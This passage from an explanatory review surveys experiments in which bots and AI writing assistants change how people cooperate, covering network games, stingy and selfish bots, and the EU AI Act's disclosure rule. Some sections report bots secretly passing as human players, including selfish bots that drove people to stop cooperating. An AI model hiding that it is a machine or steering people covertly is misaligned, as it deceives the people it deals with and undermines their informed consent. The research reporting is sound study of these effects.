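If hiding a bot's identity improves cooperation, people might agree not to be told they are dealing with one. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the people who interact with the bot must make that decision. But a bot cannot ask permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot, so people would have to agree on a general policy in advance. The researchers compare this to orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen, where the jury accepts not knowing who is playing. They acknowledge that blind auditions make hiring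 fairer as well as more efficient, whereas hiding a bot's identity improves efficiency but may harm people's dignity.

The European Union has largely settled the matter in favour of disclosure. Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact directly with them learn, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The Act makes exceptions where this is already obvious to a reasonably observant person and for some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime, but not for bots that would achieve more cooperation by hiding that they are machines. Jiang and colleagues cite the Act as an example of a policy that their results support.

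A small robot at a table would probably count as obviously an AI, but a moderator that joined a text chat under a human name would not. This duty is only to disclose that the system is an AI, so no one would have to tell the players that the robot's soccer season was invented.

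## Other ways machines change how people treat each other

The railway robot influenced people by talking to them, but in several other experiments, machines changed how people treated each other without saying anything. These experiments can show whether the commentary's idea extends beyond one robot and one game. Many of them come from Hirokazu Shirado of Carnegie Mellon University and Christakis, whose laboratory at Yale also ran the robot experiment. Most of their machines were bots, software players with no physical body, that followed very simple rules.

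### Adding a little randomness

Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, used a colouring puzzle. Twenty players in a network each chose green, orange or purple, and the group succeeded when no two neighbours, meaning directly connected players, had the same colour. Players saw only their own colour and their neighbours' colours. They had five minutes, and their pay depended on how quickly the group succeeded.

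Sensible choices can leave such a group stuck. Suppose two neighbours are both green, and each also has an orange neighbour and a purple one. If either switches colour, they will only replace one clash with another, so both may stay green. Someone has to make a choice that looks wrong and may cause more clashes for a while before the group can find a solution.

The researchers recruited 4,000 people for 230 games. In most games, three bots replaced three people without the players' knowledge. A bot normally chose whichever colour reduced clashes with its neighbours, but some bots picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers also varied whether the bots had the most neighbours, the fewest, or a random position.

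Of the nine combinations, only bots with 10% randomness in the best-connected positions helped. With these bots, the median time to a solution fell from 232.4 seconds to 103.1 (P = 0.015), and groups solved 17 of 20 games, compared with 20 of 30 without bots. People with no direct connection to a bot also benefited. Bots that never acted randomly made the people around them more rigid, while bots with 30% randomness unsettled the whole network.

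A single P value of 0.015 among nine comparisons is fairly weak evidence. But the researchers got similar results in another 20 games, with 340 people who knew that bots were playing. That makes the finding more credible and suggests that such bots can work even when people know about them.

The railway game had fixed scores, but this experiment shows that a simple machine can make a group perform better. It doesn't show that a machine has an advantage over a person who behaves the same way. In the games without bots, groups did best when their best-connected players made a moderate number of apparently wrong choices. People grew less satisfied with their fellow players as the bots became more random.

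### Changing who is connected to whom

Cooperation is harder when helping others costs something. Shirado and Christakis (2020) studied this in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* with a public-goods game, in which people can pay to benefit others or keep their money and still benefit from what others pay. Groups of 16 people played online for 30 rounds, starting with one dollar each. Players could cooperate by paying five cents per neighbour to give each neighbour ten cents, or defect by paying nothing.

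A player whose four neighbours all cooperated received 40 cents. Cooperating in return cost 20 cents, so defecting paid better in that round, but if everyone defected, nobody earned anything. Players had to treat all their neighbours alike, so they couldn't punish one defector without also hurting the neighbours who cooperated.

They could, however, change neighbours. After each round, the software gave about 5% of pairs a chance to make or break a connection, and showed the person deciding how the other had just behaved. In some groups, each person also had a bot as a neighbour, and the bot offered extra chances of this kind, which the person could decline. The kind of offer made a large difference to how many people cooperated:

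| What the bots offered | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A change to a random connection | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new connection to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to drop a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

The study involved 1,024 people in 64 networks, but each row of the table comes from only eight networks, or 128 people. The rise from 60.4% to 79.4% was significant (P = 0.020), and in a model of individual decisions this approach beat every alternative. Part of the benefit probably came from having more chances to change partners, because random offers alone prevented the usual decline. Helping people to drop defectors seems to have produced the increase.

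Introducing people to cooperators gave defectors more people to exploit, and cooperation fell about as far as it did without bots. This approach is closer to what a tactful human facilitator might try, since it gives defectors a chance to join better company. Shirado's talk abstract, *Bot interventions in networked human cooperation*, likewise reports that personalised interventions did not work and sometimes made things worse, but it gives no figures.

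Setting a good example also failed. Cooperation declined as usual when the bots cooperated every time or copied their neighbour's last choice. But in *Human-machine social systems*, a review of research on groups of people and machines, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) conclude that a few hidden bots that always cooperate can increase cooperation, especially if they interact with many different people.

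In a second experiment, Shirado and Christakis put one bot with five connections into each of eight groups. When a neighbour defected, the bot dropped that connection and connected to a cooperator instead. When a neighbour cooperated, the bot suggested dropping any defector among the neighbour's connections. If there were none, it suggested a new connection to another cooperator. Cooperation improved (P < 0.001), even though more than half of the bot's later interventions were suggestions of new connections, which had failed when bots did nothing else. These suggestions seem to have worked once people had dropped the defectors around them.

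Shirado and Christakis describe their bots as "a kind of social catalyst". Like the railway robot, the bots that helped people drop defectors still worked when people knew they were bots and knew which offers came from them. People may distrust a bot as a partner and still accept its help in choosing human partners.

But these bots worked through what the researchers call "decentralized ostracism", whereas the commentary's social catalyst makes sure that everyone contributes. Some defectors did start to cooperate, but a workplace that cut people off after one selfish decision could lose colleagues who usually cooperate. The researchers also warn that tightly connected groups may become more prone to groupthink. The share of bots may also matter. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) found, in a mathematical model without human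 players, that a moderate share of bots supports cooperation best, because too many stop cooperators from clustering.

### Withholding resources

One of these bots helped people by giving them nothing. Shirado, Hou and Jung (2023), in *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks*, arranged five players in a line. In each of ten rounds, every player received 30 units that were worthless to them but worth money to their neighbours, so they lost nothing by giving and only had to decide how much to give to whom. The players at the two ends were in a weak position because they had only one neighbour. The players next to them did best because they could trade with either an end player or the player in the centre.

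The researchers recruited 496 people for 120 of these networks and replaced one person in most of them with a bot. Some bots shared everything in proportion to what their neighbours had given them, and others shared nothing. When a bot that shared nothing was in the centre, the people's average satisfaction rose from 0.59 to 1.10, on a scale from −3 to 3.

This happened because the bot's neighbours got nothing from it and turned to the end players instead. The line then worked like two separate pairs of people giving to each other. The end players' satisfaction rose from −0.43 to 1.36, while that of their better-placed neighbours fell from 1.62 to 0.81. Average earnings fell from 223.2 units to 206.7, although this difference was not significant.

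Moving the bot one place along the line reversed the effect, leaving an end player with no partner and lowering average satisfaction from 0.35 to −0.16. The P values for the overall rise and fall were 0.044 and 0.049, both from one-sided tests, which can detect a change only in the predicted direction. The researchers had registered their predictions beforehand, so using one-sided tests was legitimate, but neither result would be statistically significant at the usual threshold in a two-sided test.

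Shirado and colleagues, who include Malte Jung from the robot experiment, suggest that stingy bots can be social catalysts because they behave so differently from people. Every human player shared something during the game. Bots that reciprocated, as people tend to, mostly had little effect. This is the closest the network experiments come to supporting Rahwan, Crandall and Bonnefon's preference for machines that don't imitate people.

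There are two reasons for caution. A reciprocating bot did raise satisfaction in one position, next to an end player, where it treated its neighbours more fairly than people did. And a central bot that gives nothing is much like an empty seat, which might have worked just as well, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Helping people write to each other

Language models can influence a group through the words its members exchange. A well-known example is the "Habermas Machine", which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. Participants wrote their opinions on a political question, and the system drafted a statement that the whole group might endorse, then revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators. But the participants communicated only through the system, so the study is better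 evidence about finding agreement than about how people treat each other in conversation.

Two randomised experiments studied people who did talk directly. In *Relational AI*, Claggett, Kraut and Shirado (2025) had 482 people chat with a partner who either shared or opposed their views, and then play a cooperation game. Some participants received suggested messages that matched their own views and style. Others received "socially aware" suggestions, whose style also depended on whether the partner agreed with them. The suggestions based only on the user widened the gap in cooperation between like-minded and opposed pairs. The socially aware suggestions closed it by raising cooperation in opposed pairs to the level in like-minded pairs. Shirado (2025) explains in slides about the experiment, *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI*, that the socially aware help changed how people said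 things but not what they said.

Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025), in *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups*, tested a similar idea in larger gatherings. They put 557 people into 60 online sessions, where groups of two to four discussed a controversial political topic. After each of four three-minute rounds, people could stay in their group, join another or start a new one. One third of the sessions had no AI help. In the rest, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested messages that either expressed only the user's position or also took account of the other members' positions.

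With the socially aware suggestions, people ended up in groups with more varied opinions. The researchers measured this with a score from −1 to 1 that rises as people gather with those who agree with them. The score fell by an average of 0.135, a significant difference from the sessions without AI (P = 0.004). The suggestions that focused on the user did not significantly change this score but increased the distance between the opinions of different groups (P = 0.004). With or without AI help, people changed their opinions in only 6.4% of cases, and about a third of people switched groups after each round. The difference therefore came mainly from which groups they moved to.

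This experiment also helps interpret the main result of the railway game, which was that people talked more. Suggestions that focused on the user increased the number of messages by up to 38%, more than the socially aware ones did. But more messages were associated with more sorting by opinion, unless the messages were also friendly. More conversation therefore does not always mean that a group is getting on better. It is a better sign in the railway game, because players also described their groups as more positive and more fun.

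Both experiments count against the idea that cruder machines help more. Huq and colleagues used the same model for both kinds of help and changed only its instructions, and the version told to consider other people did more to bring opponents together. Such consideration is part of the tact that Rahwan, Crandall and Bonnefon expected to be difficult for machines. However, the railway robot was a visible member of the group, while these models were writing assistants working behind the scenes, so nobody had to save face for them.

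This kind of help has drawbacks. People sent 96% of the suggestions they used without editing them, and they wrote about a quarter fewer messages themselves. Those who relied most on the AI also sent the most messages, which could let them dominate the discussion.

Some evidence comes from more realistic settings. The blog post *Chatbots Can Help To Calm Intergroup Conflicts* quotes researchers who added an AI facilitator to an online discussion platform and found less prejudice and anxiety towards other ethnic groups than in a control group. *How AI Will Rewire Us* (Christakis, 2019) describes a much simpler intervention by the political scientist Kevin Munger, whose bots replied to people who had sent racist abuse online and reminded them that their target was a human being. In some circumstances, this reduced a person's racist language for more than a month.

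### Machines that damage cooperation

Christakis also describes an experiment in which bots seriously harmed cooperation. Several thousand people played an online game in which they could keep their money or give it to their neighbours, and the researchers doubled whatever they gave. About two thirds of players were generous at first. The researchers then found that a few selfish bots posing as people could make the other players selfish too, until eventually the humans stopped cooperating altogether.

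The magazine article includes few figures and no results for groups without bots. Cooperation often declines even without bots, as it did in the 2020 public-goods game, where it fell to 36.4%. The selfish bots may therefore have sped up and completed a decline that also had other causes.

Earlier research makes it plausible that machines influence how people treat each other. Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, ran 113 experiments with networks of 24 people. Players were as likely to give less when their neighbours gave little as to give more when their neighbours gave a lot. Generosity spread only to direct neighbours, so one generous bot may not improve a whole network.

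Selfish bots and stingy bots behaved similarly but had opposite effects, perhaps because the games had different rules. In the game Christakis describes, people could respond to a selfish neighbour by keeping their own money. In the stingy-bot experiment, units a player kept were worthless, so it made more sense to give them to somebody else. Real groups probably resemble the first game more often, because people who feel exploited can usually stop helping.

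A machine can also do harm by making cooperation unnecessary. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had pairs of people remotely drive small robot cars towards each other over ten rounds. Each driver wanted to reach the other end quickly, but someone had to give way. Shirado sets out the payoffs as a version of the game of chicken, where *b* is the benefit of getting through and *c* is the smaller cost of swerving:

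| | The other driver goes straight | The other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| You go straight | 0 | *b* |
| You swerve | *b* − *c* | *b* − *c* |

The fair solution is to take turns swerving, which earns each driver an average of *b* − *c*/2. With automatic steering, the cars avoid the crash by themselves if both drivers go straight, and each driver earns *b* − *c*\*, where *c*\* is a smaller cost than *c*. Going straight then earns a driver more than swerving whatever the other driver does, so neither has a selfish reason to give way. But if *c*\* is more than half of *c*, both would still earn more by taking turns.

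Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, report that automatic steering made drivers less likely to take turns giving way to each other, and that this effect continued after the researchers switched the steering off. According to Shirado, drivers' satisfaction did not differ between conditions, so people may not notice the loss. Yasseri and colleagues caution that a habit that outlasts one experiment is not yet a social norm, and that only longer studies could show whether it becomes one. They conclude that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation.

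### Machines that imitate people badly

The clearest evidence against humanlike machines comes from a group-formation game that Takko and others studied in 2021. As Tsvetkova and colleagues describe it, the researchers trained bots on human behaviour and mixed them with people. The mixed groups performed worse than groups of only people or only bots, because the bots used information less efficiently and adapted more slowly. Since bot-only groups did better, the problem seems to have been the combination of people and bots rather than the bots alone.

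Tsvetkova and colleagues consider this result alongside the colouring puzzle and suggest that simple, openly non-human bots may be more useful than bots that imitate people superficially but can't learn and adapt. Their claim is close to the commentary's view but narrower, because it does not rule out machines that imitate people well. The socially aware writing assistants helped by responding to the people in each conversation.

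The review also finds that adding a bot often influences a group, but not necessarily more than adding a person would. Unlike the railway game, the network experiments compared bots with the people they replaced, and some bots did better. But those people were ordinary players, not the gifted facilitators the commentary describes.
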